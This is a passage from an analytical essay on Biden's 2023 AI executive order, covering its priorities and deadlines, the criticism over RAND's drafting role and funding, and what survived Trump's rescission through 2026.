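The table gives some support to the view that concern about catastrophe prevailed. Of the three worries, only this one led Biden to impose a major new duty on private companies, and the duty came early. An official told reporters before the signing that safety and security items had the earliest deadlines. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a summary for the legal publication Lawfare, notes that the section on safety and security is the longest. The White House also put safety tests first in its fact sheet, which The Markup published with a reporter's annotations (Keegan, 2023, *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*).

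Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in the order. Ninety percent of those in the safety section had a specific deadline, compared with 64 percent in the civil-rights section and half in the privacy section. The Stanford researchers had found that agencies carried out the tasks in earlier AI orders much more often, or at least more visibly, when they had deadlines.

These figures somewhat overstate how far concerns about catastrophe prevailed. The safety section includes the work on labeling AI-generated content, so not all its deadlines concern catastrophe. Some civil-rights tasks had early deadlines too. The Justice Department had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices, and OMB's guidance on government AI was due four months before NIST's guidelines for testing dangerous models. Most importantly, Biden may have acted more forcefully on catastrophic risk simply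 because the Defense Production Act gave him the authority.

The view that civil rights remained a priority is also partly right. When Stanford HAI sorted the order's requirements by subject, equity and civil rights had more than almost any other. Only hiring AI experts for the government clearly had more, with 21, although safety standards, infrastructure and weapons had 23 when grouped together. The required practices for government AI went well beyond what the Blueprint had achieved on its own. But many of the other civil-rights provisions only ask officials to "consider" something, and the report on policing was not due for a full year. People who, like Robert Williams, had been harmed by a police mistake had the most reason to be disappointed.

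Politico offered a different explanation, which Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quoted the day after the signing. Politico called the order a "111-page laundry list" that both the technology industry and its critics had quickly supported. It took the length of the list as a sign that the White House was trying "to paper over the growing tension" between rival groups, some of them influential in the Democratic Party.

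Reed thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones were both right, and an order that gives tasks to more than 50 federal bodies has room for both. But agencies had few AI experts and could not do everything at once, so the deadlines set their priorities. Biden also had to decide whether the police and intelligence agencies would follow the same rules as everyone else, and the civil-rights groups mostly lost on that question.

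Concern about weapons and cyberattacks appears to have gained the most new legal force, while civil-rights advocates turned part of an existing policy into binding rules for the government. Fear of extinction gained very little beyond the clause on human control. Biden apparently cared about deception more than almost any other AI risk, but the provisions on it were the weakest, so the force of a provision is a poor measure of how much he had heard about the subject.

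Similar caution applies to provisions that match particular advice. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a trial version of the National AI Research Resource, which Li and Reich had supported in their article about meeting Biden. It also told officials to make visas easier for AI experts to get, as Oren Etzioni had wanted. But a federal task force had already recommended the research resource, and the order cites the task force's work. Li and Reich may have strengthened Biden's interest in an idea that officials would have included anyway.

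### Praise and objections

The first reactions were largely favorable. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) quoted the view that the order was "really the first time where the government is ahead of things". By late January 2024, officials said that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, including the start of the reporting rules for dangerous models, according to Axios (2024). This was the administration's own assessment.

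Conservatives objected mainly to those rules. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (January 2024) reported that critics considered it executive overreach to apply a 74-year-old emergency law to AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said "There's not a national emergency" on AI. The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the law.

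Rounds had a point, since no disaster had happened and the order did not declare an emergency over AI. Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, for a separate rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. But the reports were meant to show whether a model was dangerous before anyone used it in an attack, and waiting for an emergency would have defeated that purpose. The objection is stronger on who should decide, because Congress had not given the president a law on AI testing, and a company could reasonably ask why an old statute about industrial production covered its test results.

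### Did outside money shape the text?

Weeks after the signing, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a large policy research organization, had helped draft the order. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, told RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that RAND had "an outsized role" in the order, especially in the section on safety and security. Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. He also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September.

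The critics were concerned about RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to the foundation's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Cruz put the foundation's gifts to RAND's AI work that year at $16 million. The foundation had also supported Buchanan's research center at Georgetown. Matheny was also one of five trustees who help oversee Anthropic. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) linked the reporting rules to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has funded much research on catastrophic risk from AI.

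RAND denied part of this. Its spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but said researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. Matheny had worked in the White House, but the Washington Examiner reported that he left in June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

RAND's answer makes it likely that its researchers influenced the safety section. The matching recommendations are weaker evidence, because companies and officials had been discussing similar ideas since at least the spring. These accounts don't show that a donor chose the wording, and the October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The money may still have mattered indirectly, because it supported experts who could supply detailed proposals on dangerous models when officials needed them.

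Cruz's letter is much less reliable about what the order did. The reporting rules applied only above the computing thresholds, but he wrote that the safety section covered every company developing or even considering an AI model. The labeling rules covered the government's own content, but he called the section a plan to control speech.

### What survived the rescission

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed it. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, accused him of "creating chaos" for the people developing and using AI (Center for American Progress, *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). According to the Cato Institute, officials also had to look for actions taken under the order that might obstruct Trump's new policy. Some of Biden's ideas later returned in a different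 form.

The duty to report on dangerous models ended with the order. But on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the National Security Agency would run classified tests and that companies would take part voluntarily. Government testing goes further than Biden's order, which relied on companies' accounts of their own tests, but the new order is weaker in that companies can refuse. It is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the administration completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing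 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that states including New York and California have passed binding laws on the most advanced models. That June, members of both parties in Congress were discussing a bill to temporarily override some state AI laws. The think tank Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had created and scrapped the rules for these models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

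The civil-rights provisions fared worse. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* describes how a Trump memo on federal AI moved from Biden's rights-based approach toward one based on levels of risk. The administration also told agencies to disregard disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it harms one group much more than others. Few algorithms use race openly, so this doctrine is one of the main ways to challenge a biased one. Trump also issued an order on "Preventing Woke AI" to stop agencies from buying language models designed to promote diversity in their answers. Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress's civil-rights statutes remain in force, since Biden's order had only told agencies how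 to use them.

Trump ended the work on labels before it was finished. Under the order's deadlines, OMB's instructions for marking government content could have come as late as June 2025, five months after he rescinded the order. The companies' promises to develop watermarks did not depend on the order, so rescinding it did not cancel them, but the government had never been able to enforce them.
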